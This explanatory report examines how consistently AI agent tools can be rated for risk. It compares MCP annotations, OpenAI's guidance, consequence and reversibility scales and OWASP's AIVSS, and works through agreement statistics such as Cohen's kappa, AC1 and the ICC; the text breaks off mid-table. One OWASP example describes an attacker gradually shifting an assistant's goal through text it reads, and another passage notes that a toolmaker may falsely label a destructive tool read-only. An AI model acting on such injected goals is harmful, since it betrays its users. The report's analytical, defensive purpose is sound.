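# How reliably can the risk of an AI agent's capabilities be rated?

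## What is being rated, and what would make a rating reliable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools. A tool is a function the agent uses to read or change something outside itself, for example to open a file, look up a customer or make a payment. Developers, security teams and regulators increasingly sort these capabilities into risk levels and attach rules to the levels, so that an agent may use a low-risk tool freely but needs a person's approval for a high-risk one. Relying on such rules means assuming that two competent people would give the same capability the same level, and that the level would be right. These assumptions are hard to test because people often mean different things by "the risk of a tool", and because the usual statistics of agreement can be misleading when most tools are harmless.

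Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over sixteen months, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. A small program called an MCP server makes one or more tools available. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name and a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The tool's maker may also attach annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive".

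An office assistant agent might have four tools, which let it read files, fetch web pages, edit records in a customer database and send email. When an employee asks it to tell a client that a meeting has moved, the language model inside the agent selects the email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and text, and the server sends the message. A call's permissions, the authority under which it runs, determine what it can reach. The file tool may have access to one project folder or to the whole company drive, including payroll, and its name and description can be the same in both cases.

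### Tool, call, deployment or agent

Someone who sets out to rate the assistant's ability to send email can attach the rating to at least four different objects.

One thing that can be rated is the tool itself. Stein used a language model to classify each tool from its public documentation. Under this method, an email tool counts as an action tool no matter who uses it or for what purpose, and Stein acknowledges that the method misses the context of use.

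A rating can also apply to a single tool call with its arguments filled in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, and Claude could see the surrounding instructions and conversation. At this level, a lunch invitation to a colleague and a message that sends the payroll file to an outside address are rated separately, even though both are sent with the same tool.

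A rater can also judge the deployment, meaning the assistant as one company runs it, with its permissions, data and approval steps. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, notes that any risk-based classification of tools will depend on deployment conditions. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly argue that a tool that searches email can't be called safe or dangerous until one knows what other tools the agent has.

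The last object that can be rated is the agent as a product, regardless of who installs it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores an agent from its orchestration code, the program that ties the model to its tools, without running it. Anthropic would object to treating autonomy as a property of the product, since it regards autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together.

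Because of these choices, raters can disagree and all be right. A rater who considers the email tool in general may call it high-risk, because it can send any text to anyone and nobody can recall the message. A colleague looking at the lunch invitation will call it low-risk. A security officer who knows that the company blocks outside addresses and holds every message for approval may choose medium. A study that pooled their ratings would find poor agreement, and training the raters on the meaning of "high" would not fix it, because they first need to agree on what they are rating.

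### Severity, likelihood and risk

Raters can agree on what they are rating and still estimate different quantities. Severity is how bad the outcome is if something goes wrong. Likelihood is how probable that outcome is in a given setting. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them.

Raters who think mainly about likelihood can rank two tools in the opposite order from raters who think about severity or expected loss. Suppose that one in 100 of the office assistant's record edits overwrites a customer's phone number, and that each mistake costs $5 to fix. Suppose also that one in 100,000 of its emails sends a confidential contract to the wrong person, at a cost of $50,000. An edit is a thousand times more likely to go wrong than an email, but the email mistake is ten thousand times more severe. The expected loss is 5 cents per edit and 50 cents per email, so the email tool carries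 ten times the risk.

The names of published scales do not always match what they measure. Anthropic calls its score a risk score but describes a scale of severity, from actions with no consequences if something goes wrong to actions that could cause substantial harm. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, also measures severity. Claude, which assigned Anthropic's scores, had no fixed criteria for each point on the scale, and Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions, not as precise measurements. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and a rater who knew might well have scored them differently.

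The severity of an action depends partly on whether it is reversible, meaning that someone with the authority to do so can restore the previous state. A company can restore an overwritten record from a backup, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. Such a small percentage makes agreement between raters harder to measure.

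### Agreement, repetition and truth

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same rating. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same rating on a later occasion. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* frames these as two questions a doctor might ask: would my colleagues reach my diagnosis, and would I reach it again? A rater whose ratings of the same item change from week to week cannot reliably agree with anyone else, but two raters can each be consistent over time and still disagree with each other.

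A rating is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raters can agree with one another and still give invalid ratings. For example, two reviewers might both mark the file tool as low-risk because reading changes nothing, and both overlook the payroll folder.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, by the statistician Bland, describes a study in which researchers asked 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once by questionnaire and once by interview. Reliability was good, with 91.5% giving the same answer both times. But a child who smoked and denied it twice counts towards the 91.5%, and only an outside standard could show that the answers were false. For agents, that standard would be something like a record of what went wrong with which tools.

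### Why 90% agreement can mean two things

The obvious measure of agreement, the percentage of items on which raters match, can be high even when one rater doesn't distinguish between items at all. Bland illustrates this with an invented set of 100 subjects, of whom observer A classes 20 as "yes" and the rest as "no". Observers B and C each match A on 80% of the subjects, but C answered "no" every time. Similarly, in a catalogue where most tools are low-risk, a reviewer who rated every tool "low" without examining it would agree with a careful reviewer on most of them.

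Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two raters would give the same label if each used the labels at the same rates as before but chose independently of the other. In Bland's example, kappa is 0.37 for observers A and B, and 0 for A and C.

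Suppose two raters label the tools in two catalogues, each with 100 tools, as "low" or "high" risk. Most tools in the first catalogue are low-risk, while the second is evenly divided between low-risk and high-risk tools. In each catalogue, the raters disagree on ten tools, and each rater labels five of those ten "high".

| Catalogue | Both say low | Both say high | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
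|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly low-risk | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Evenly mixed | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the mostly low-risk catalogue, each rater says "low" 90 times and "high" 10 times. Two people assigning labels at those rates without looking at the tools would both say "low" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "high" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The raters agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44. In the evenly mixed catalogue, chance agreement is only 50%, so the raters' 90% is 40 of a possible 50 points above chance, and kappa is 0.80. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through the mostly one-sided case with the labels "pass" and "fail", and calls the agreement beyond chance only moderate.

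For risk ratings, the lower figure can reflect a real drop in agreement about which tools are dangerous, though many researchers regard it as an artefact, known in the literature as the prevalence paradox or prevalence problem. In the evenly mixed catalogue, each rater calls 50 tools high-risk and the other agrees about 45 of them. In the mostly low-risk catalogue, each rater calls ten tools high-risk and the other agrees about five. Agreement on high-risk tools therefore falls from 90% to 50%, but overall agreement stays at about 90% because both raters call 85 of the tools in the second catalogue low-risk. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) cites Cicchetti and Feinstein's observation that a researcher may want separate figures for agreement on positive and on negative answers. Those separate figures are worth asking for when a "high" rating triggers a safeguard.

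Bland also gives a formula for how kappa changes with the rarity of a category. Let *p* be the true share of high-risk items and *q* the probability that a rater classifies an item correctly, the same for both kinds of item. Then, if the raters' mistakes are independent,

κ = p(1 − p) / ( q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p) )

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, whatever share of the items is high-risk. Their kappa, however, is 0.81 when half the items are high-risk, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.12 when 0.8% are, which is the share of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample. The low value reflects a real difficulty, because 95% accuracy is not good enough for finding something that rare. Among 1,000 calls, about eight would be irreversible, and each rater would flag about 57, nearly 50 of them wrongly.

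Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items being rated as much as on the raters. Researchers who fill half their sample with dangerous tools, to have enough to study, will get a higher kappa than the same raters would on an ordinary catalogue.

Some alternatives to kappa are less sensitive to prevalence. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which assumes that both categories are equally common. This measure gives 0.80 for both catalogues of tools. The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one category becomes more common than the other. It gives 0.88 for the mostly low-risk catalogue and 0.80 for the evenly mixed one, whereas kappa is higher for the evenly mixed one.

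The gap between these measures also appears in real data. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, two annotators checked samples from an automated pipeline. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one of them chose the dominant label every time, while AC1 stayed high. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about 13 of 14 models. Both papers attribute the low values to skewed data and rely on AC1. AC1 is a fair choice if the question is whether the raters usually agree. But an annotator who never uses the rarer label is like Bland's observer C, and such data contain no evidence that the pair could recognise a bad item.

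### More raters and finer scales

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa from two raters to many by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If four of five raters call a tool low-risk, six of the ten possible pairs agree. The observed agreement is the average of that share over all the tools. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Bland reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for ten analysts who sorted 40 statements from family discussions into three roles. The result was highly statistically significant, which established that the analysts were not guessing, but they still split four, four and two on one statement.

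Risk scales usually have more than two levels, and confusing "low" with "medium" is a smaller mistake than confusing "low" with "critical". Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses, so the result depends on how much credit they give. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point feasibility scale. They agreed on five and differed by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 when the penalty for disagreement grew in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.74 when it grew with the square of that distance. *Beyond Training* specified the squared version before anyone compared the ratings, which is the right precaution, and also reported the raw counts.

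Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and has a version for ordered scales. For the two catalogues of tools, it is 0.45 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats Krippendorff's own guidance that 0.80 or above is satisfactory, values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor agreement.

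For numerical scores, such as a risk score from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as a ratio of variances. Applied to tools, it reads

ICC = variance between tools / (variance between tools + unwanted variance)

An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the tools, and the rest comes from the raters and noise. Like kappa, the ICC drops when the tools are similar.

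The ICC also has a consistency form and an absolute-agreement form, and absolute agreement is the relevant one wherever a rule has a fixed threshold. Suppose one rater scores four tools 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The consistency form gives a perfect 1 because it ignores the constant gap of two points, while the absolute-agreement form gives 0.77 because it counts the gap as unwanted variance. If a company requires approval for every tool that scores 7 or more, the first rater sends one tool for approval and the second sends two.

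A constant gap of this kind can have reasons behind it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI-written replies to mental-health messages on eight factors. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and on one factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most harm. Interviews showed that each was applying a coherent clinical outlook. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third prioritized culture.

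Three raters in one specialty cannot show how common this is, but it could also happen with the office assistant. A rater who thinks first of privacy would consistently score the file tool above the record-editing tool, one who thinks first of lost work would reverse that order, and their average score would represent neither view.

### "Fair", "good" and other labels

Papers commonly describe these statistics with adjectives, most often using the scale in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On that scale a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent names for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same records.

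Later authors have set different cutoffs. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* gives both the Landis and Koch labels and a stricter scale by McHugh, on which a kappa of 0.70 is "moderate" instead of "substantial". The 0.44 from the mostly low-risk catalogue is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale and "weak" on McHugh's. Labels for the ICC also vary. An ICC of 0.45 is "poor" by the guideline that *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows and "fair" by the one in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*. Stein describes a kappa of 0.3 for one classification of MCP servers as "fair agreement", but the label adds no information beyond the number itself.

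Bland and Liljequist and colleagues both hold that how reliable a rating must be depends on what it is for. A kappa of 0.44 may be enough for estimating how much of a catalogue is high-risk, since both raters in the example rate ten of the 100 tools as high-risk. It is not enough for deciding which tools the office assistant may use without asking, because one rater would hold back ten tools for approval and the other would let five of those run unattended.

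## How do current schemes assign a risk level to an agent's tool?

The schemes available to developers range from four yes-or-no labels to a formula that gives a score out of 10. Some require a rater to know only the tool's description, while others also require the arguments of a particular call or whether a backup exists. Most of these differences appear when rating two of the office assistant's tools, its email tool and the one it uses to edit files in an employee's private folder.

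### Yes-or-no labels

Since March 2025, MCP has let a tool's maker attach four true-or-false annotations to the tool. The client, which is the application that runs the agent and connects it to MCP servers, decides what to do with them.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
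| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add to them | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Treat what comes back as untrusted |

The annotations don't combine into a risk level, and each client has its own way of turning them into a decision. Of the 16 possible combinations, about ten differ in practice, because the destructive and idempotent labels matter mainly for tools that change something.

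If a tool's maker sets no annotations, the Model Context Protocol's defaults describe the worst case: a tool that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. An unlabeled weather lookup therefore has the same profile as an unlabeled tool for deleting databases. Many servers come without annotations, and the protocol's maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

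A dishonest maker can also label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. There is no good answer for the read-only label, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the label is true. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment) wherever someone needs a guarantee. They also report that most clients treat every installed server as trusted, so a false label from one may well go unchallenged.

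Even honest toolmakers have to guess, especially about the open-world label. The Model Context Protocol's documentation for programmers gives web search as an example of an open world and memory access as an example of a closed one. Most business software falls between the two. Outreach, a sales software company, gives all its MCP tools the open-world label in its guide, *Tool Annotations*, because they reach the company's backend. Another company could reasonably call its backend a closed domain. The protocol's maintainers accept that "external" may mean outside the corporate network or only outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

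### Low, medium or high

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) advises teams to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high. The rating depends on factors such as whether the tool can write or only read, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic response, such as a check before a high-risk function runs or a handover to a person.

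OpenAI's guide doesn't define its three risk levels or give a rule for combining the four factors. The assistant's email tool has write access and sends messages that nobody can unsend, but it needs only an ordinary account and spends no money. A rater following the guide could go by the worst factor and call the tool high-risk, or weigh all four together and settle on medium.

In the guide, OpenAI recommends human oversight for canceling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments until confidence in the agent grows. The size of a refund is an argument of the call, so the same tool can pay out $5 or $5,000. A single rating for the refund tool will be too strict for the small payment or too lax for the large one.

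### Five levels of consequence

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, wrote short definitions for each level of their scale. They were working on agents that have thousands of tools available and must search for a handful that suit the request. To make that search favor safer tools, they rated 6,108 tools on this rubric:

| Level | What belongs there |
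|---|---|
| L1, safe | Tools that only read, with no side effects and no sensitive access |
| L2, low | Minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that isn't sensitive |
| L3, medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting writes |
| L4, high | Actions that nobody can undo, or power over security settings or the system as a whole |
| L5, critical | Harm on a large scale, breaking into systems, or a grave loss of privacy |

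Three AI systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, each assigned a tool a risk level based on its name and description. If their ratings were at most one level apart, the median stood; otherwise, the researchers reviewed the tool themselves. The raters had to ignore how a particular call might use the tool and where it would run.

The definitions narrow the choice, but most of the levels join several considerations with an "or", so a tool can fit two levels at once. Editing a private file is L2 if the employee keeps backups, because it is then a minor reversible action, but it is also L3 because it is a lasting write. Sending email is irreversible, which puts it in L4 with tools that change security settings, even though most emails do no harm. A rater who imagines an email with the payroll file attached could argue for L5.

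### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, leave severity aside and classify calls by whether anyone can undo them.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact previous state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
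| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without approval |

R1 requires that someone has recorded the previous state in full, that the agent already has the authority to restore it, and that no outside party has seen or acted on the change. An audit log of file edits might meet only the first of these conditions.

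Waghmare and Sufi's software classifies a call by first looking up the tool in a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Each entry has a base class that reflects the tool's broadest effect, and may also have rules for particular arguments. The software checks these rules in order and applies the first that matches. The rules have to be narrow. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call functions that write, so the first word alone doesn't justify a lower class.

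For a tool outside the registry, the software uses MCP annotations if they come from a trusted server. Read-only tools are rated R0. Other tools are R4 if they are open-world, R3 if they are closed-world and destructive, and R1 if they are closed-world and not destructive. Without trusted annotations, a call to an unregistered tool is R4. No combination of annotations leads to R2, because MCP has no label for the cost of compensation. The rating can depend heavily on the guess about the open-world label. On annotations alone, every Outreach tool that writes would be R4, but the same tools would be R1 or R3 if the company had called its backend a closed domain.

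Waghmare and Sufi class an email to a client as R4 because they treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A lunch invitation to the client therefore gets the same class as a leaked contract. This is deliberate, since they mean the classes to complement a judgment of severity, but a company can't use R4 alone to find its most dangerous actions.

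The private file can be R1 if the company's system confirms that it has saved a copy before the edit goes ahead. In the file tests, the class went back to R4 without a copy. Even a saved copy may not be enough. When someone else had edited the file after the agent, restoring the whole copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved the later work if it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. The tests used a few small text files, but they show that an R1 label can depend on conditions that the label leaves out. The registry had also classed commits in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, as R1, but the documented way of undoing a commit lost information when a merge was in progress.

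### A score out of 10

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a numerical approach in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 and was still the current version in the middle of the year, according to the security company Spektion. AIVSS scores a vulnerability in an agent, not a tool. The rater starts with the flaw's severity under CVSS version 4.0, and then adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the consequences worse:

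Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total for ten features, each scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

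In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through the text it reads, until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, and OWASP scores the ten features as follows:

| Factor | What earns a full mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0 |
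| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behavior varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
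| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The factors sum to 6.5. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the CVSS score of 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, a high rating. Because the uplift is large, OWASP concludes that limiting the agent's autonomy or memory will help more in this case than fixing the underlying flaw.

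Changing one mark would change the rating, though. OWASP gives a full mark for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. Under its rubric, an agent gets a full mark only if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can only update its own prompts or settings gets half a mark. A rater who followed the rubric strictly would give 0.5 at most. The score would then be 6.7, which is medium.

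The mitigation factor matters even more. No flaw can score above 8.3 in an agent with partial safeguards or above 6.7 in one with strong safeguards, so even the worst flaw in a well-protected agent is rated medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report data. Its ten worked examples all assume weak safeguards. Their CVSS scores cover every band from low to critical, but seven of the examples end up rated critical and three high.

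### The two tools compared

A question mark in this table shows that the rater has to guess.

| Scheme | Send email | Edit a private file | What the rater has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP annotations | Not read-only, not idempotent, open-world, destructive (?) | Not read-only, destructive (?), idempotent (?), closed-world (?) | Whether an email that only adds a message can be destructive; whether the edit overwrites or appends; whether a cloud folder is "outside" |
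| OpenAI | Medium or high (?) | Low or medium (?) | How to combine the factors |
| Li and colleagues | L4 (?) | L2 or L3 (?) | What the email might contain; whether the edit is minor |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R4 to a client, unclear to a colleague (?) | R1 with a saved copy, R4 without (?) | Who counts as an outsider; whether a usable copy exists |
| OWASP (AIVSS) | 7.6, high (?) | 7.6, high (?) | The flaw, its CVSS score, the ten factors and the safeguards |

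The AIVSS scores are the most speculative entries, because neither tool has a score until someone names a flaw in the agent that uses it. The 7.6 assumes a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3, half marks on all ten factors, a working demonstration and no safeguards. Both tools get the same score because the factors mostly describe the agent, and the same assistant uses both. A real rater would probably give the two flaws different CVSS scores.

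A level in one scheme can't be translated into a level in another. On Li and colleagues' scale, the file tool stays near the lower end whether or not a backup exists. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the lack of a backup can move the same edit from the second-lowest class to the highest.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

An ordered scale shows which of two ratings is higher, but not by how much. L4 is worse than L3, and L3 is worse than L2, though the rubric does not make the two steps equal. Adding or averaging these levels therefore requires assuming some spacing between them, as does applying weighted kappa or the ICC. The comparison of expected losses from emails and record edits did not need this assumption, because it used dollars and frequencies, which are real quantities.

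Li and colleagues assign their five levels the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and train a model to predict that number from a tool's description. Their search then ranks each tool by its relevance minus a multiple of its predicted risk. If the multiple is 0.4, an L4 tool with a relevance of 0.80 scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and an L2 tool with a relevance of 0.65 scores 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so the safer tool ranks first. If L4 were assigned 0.5 instead, with the five levels still in the same order, the L4 tool would score 0.60 and rank first. The ranking therefore depends on the numbers chosen for the levels as well as their order. An optional filter in the same system uses only the order, and normally allows just one tool rated L3 or above into the final list.

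AIVSS does this kind of arithmetic on all ten factors. Suppose two agents each have a flaw that scores 5.0 under CVSS. One agent scores 1 on five factors and 0 on the rest, and the other scores 0.5, the value for "partial", on all ten. Both flaws get an AIVSS score of 7.4. But 0.5 is only one possible value for "partial". At 0.4, the second agent's flaw would drop to 6.9 and become medium, and at 0.6 it would rise to 7.9.

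OWASP accepts part of the objection, warning that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not mean the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across flaws and asks them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent. It intends the scores only for ranking flaws and sorting them into bands. It still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands, although changing one factor by half a mark moved the online assistant's score by about that much.

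The reply works when one flaw is at least as bad as another on every input, because the first flaw then never gets a lower AIVSS score, whatever number stands for "partial". It fails when one flaw is worse on some factors and better on others, because the ranking then depends on the number chosen for "partial". People most need a formula in these mixed cases, since they can rank the clear ones without it. OWASP's warning is about how people use the finished score, so it doesn't address the doubtful additions and multiplications used to calculate that score.

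Some designs avoid arithmetic on scores. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an independent web tool that uses the AIVSS factors, orders CVSS scores and groups them into bins. OWASP itself is working on decision trees, in which answers to a series of questions about a flaw lead directly to an action. This method doesn't require any assumption about the spacing between levels, but two people who answer a question differently can still end up with different actions.

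## How closely do people agree when they classify agent tools?

People with technical training agree fairly well on whether a tool reads or changes things, and less well on what someone could use it for. Nobody appears to have published a blinded test in which several people rate the risk of the same agent tools, so it is unknown how closely they agree on a tool's level of risk. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people sorted tools by function, judged whether actions were destructive or reversible, or scored threats to agents.

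### What a tool does and what it is for

Stein used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify all 177,436 tools in the collection, and recruited 14 people with master's degrees or PhDs in machine learning to check samples of the results. Eight of them labelled 100 tools each and six labelled 100 servers each, all without seeing the model's answers. Earlier researchers had asked people whether a model's label looked acceptable, which is a less strict check.

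| Question | Object labelled | Match with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it read, reason or act? | Tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Does it read, reason or act? | Server | 78% | 0.5 |
| Which of 11 functions does it have? | Tool | 85% | 0.5 |
| Which of 12 areas of work does it support? | Tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Which of 12 areas of work does it support? | Server | 78% | 0.32 |
| How directly can it make payments? | Server | 83% | 0.42 |
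| Is it narrow-purpose or general-purpose? | Server | 72% | 0.3 |

The figures for function cover only the tools on which a person and the model had already agreed about reading, reasoning or acting.

The percentages compare people with the model, but it is less clear whether the kappas do too. Stein calls the 0.32 a human-human figure and elsewhere describes kappa as calculated across the validators, yet the appendix lists each kappa beside the percentage agreement with the model. The 0.32 is more likely a human-human figure. About two-thirds of servers support software work, so two raters who used the labels at the catalogue's rates would agree on about 49% of servers by chance. The 78% agreement with the model would then give a kappa of about 0.57, not 0.32. If the sample resembled the catalogue, the six people agreed with the model more often than with one another.

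Agreement, measured by kappa, seems to fall as the question moves from what a tool does to what people could use it for. Part of the fall arises because Stein's validators labelled tools for some questions and servers for others. A server can bundle a tool that reads files with one that edits them, and a person who labels the server has to judge them together. But agreement also falls within each group. For single tools, kappa drops from 0.7 for whether the tool reads, reasons or acts to 0.57 for the area of work. For servers, it drops from 0.5 to 0.32, and to 0.3 for whether the purpose is general or narrow.

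The office assistant's tools show why. A rater can tell from the email tool's name and description that it acts, but not which area of work it supports. Salespeople, recruiters and systems administrators all send email, so the rater has to imagine one of them. Raters face a similar problem when they classify the file tool's purpose. Stein instructed the model to count access to one specific service as narrow and access to any directory as general, but the file tool's description doesn't specify how far its access extends. Two raters can both read the description correctly and still give different answers because they filled in the missing facts differently. Rating risk requires even more guesses of this kind, including what might go wrong and how much harm it would do.

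### Stakes borrowed from occupations

None of these kappas measures agreement about danger. Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to estimate how much is at stake when an agent uses a tool. Workers surveyed for O\*NET answer a question about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. The model matched each tool to a work task, existing tables linked the task to occupations, and the tool received those occupations' score on this question, from 0 to 100. Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and higher scores as high.

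The method can score a huge catalogue of tools without anyone having to rate each one, and it's reasonable for tracking broad trends. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, with finance as the main exception. But the score is a weak rating of any single tool, because it describes the job the tool supports. A tool that deletes a database and one that restarts a printer could both get the score of a systems administrator. Stein notes that tools linked to high-stakes occupations usually support their less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorize prescriptions.

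Matching tools to tasks is also uncertain. There are 18,796 tasks to choose from, and Stein reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on less than 70% of assignments at the more detailed levels. The published results therefore rely on the 12 broad areas of work and on groups of occupations.

### Which tools are destructive?

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to risk, namely how often a person gets the chance to stop a destructive tool. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They also sorted tools into five tiers by the confirmation the server requires before a tool runs, ranging from none to refusing to run the tool unless a person has answered.

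Two AI models with access to the source code classified 366 tools. They agreed on 95% of the confirmation tiers (kappa 0.93) and 89% of the judgments about destructiveness (kappa 0.70). Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels, and settled every label by discussion. Yao and colleagues compared only this consensus with the models' labels, so the result measures agreement between people and AI and doesn't show how often the two people agreed before they talked.

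The consensus matched the AI labels on 58 of 60 confirmation tiers (kappa 0.96). On destructiveness, it matched on 51 of the 56 tools the two people felt sure about (kappa 0.75). Leaving out the four uncertain tools probably raised that figure, because raters tend to differ on hard cases. In all five disagreements, the AI label was "destructive" and the people thought the action was reversible or harmless, as with renaming a project.

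Both comparisons show a gap between the two questions. This is probably because a coder can find a confirmation step by reading the program, while judging whether an action is "hard to undo" requires knowing facts outside the program, such as who relies on the project's old name, and deciding how much trouble counts as hard.

### One reviewer and an AI assistant

Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 150 tools from their registry, which classifies tools by whether their effects can be undone. The sample included every tool that the draft registry had placed in R1 (restorable) or R2 (compensable). Sufi classified 148 of the tools but not the other two, both payment tools, for lack of evidence about how they work.

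| Class | Draft registry | After review |
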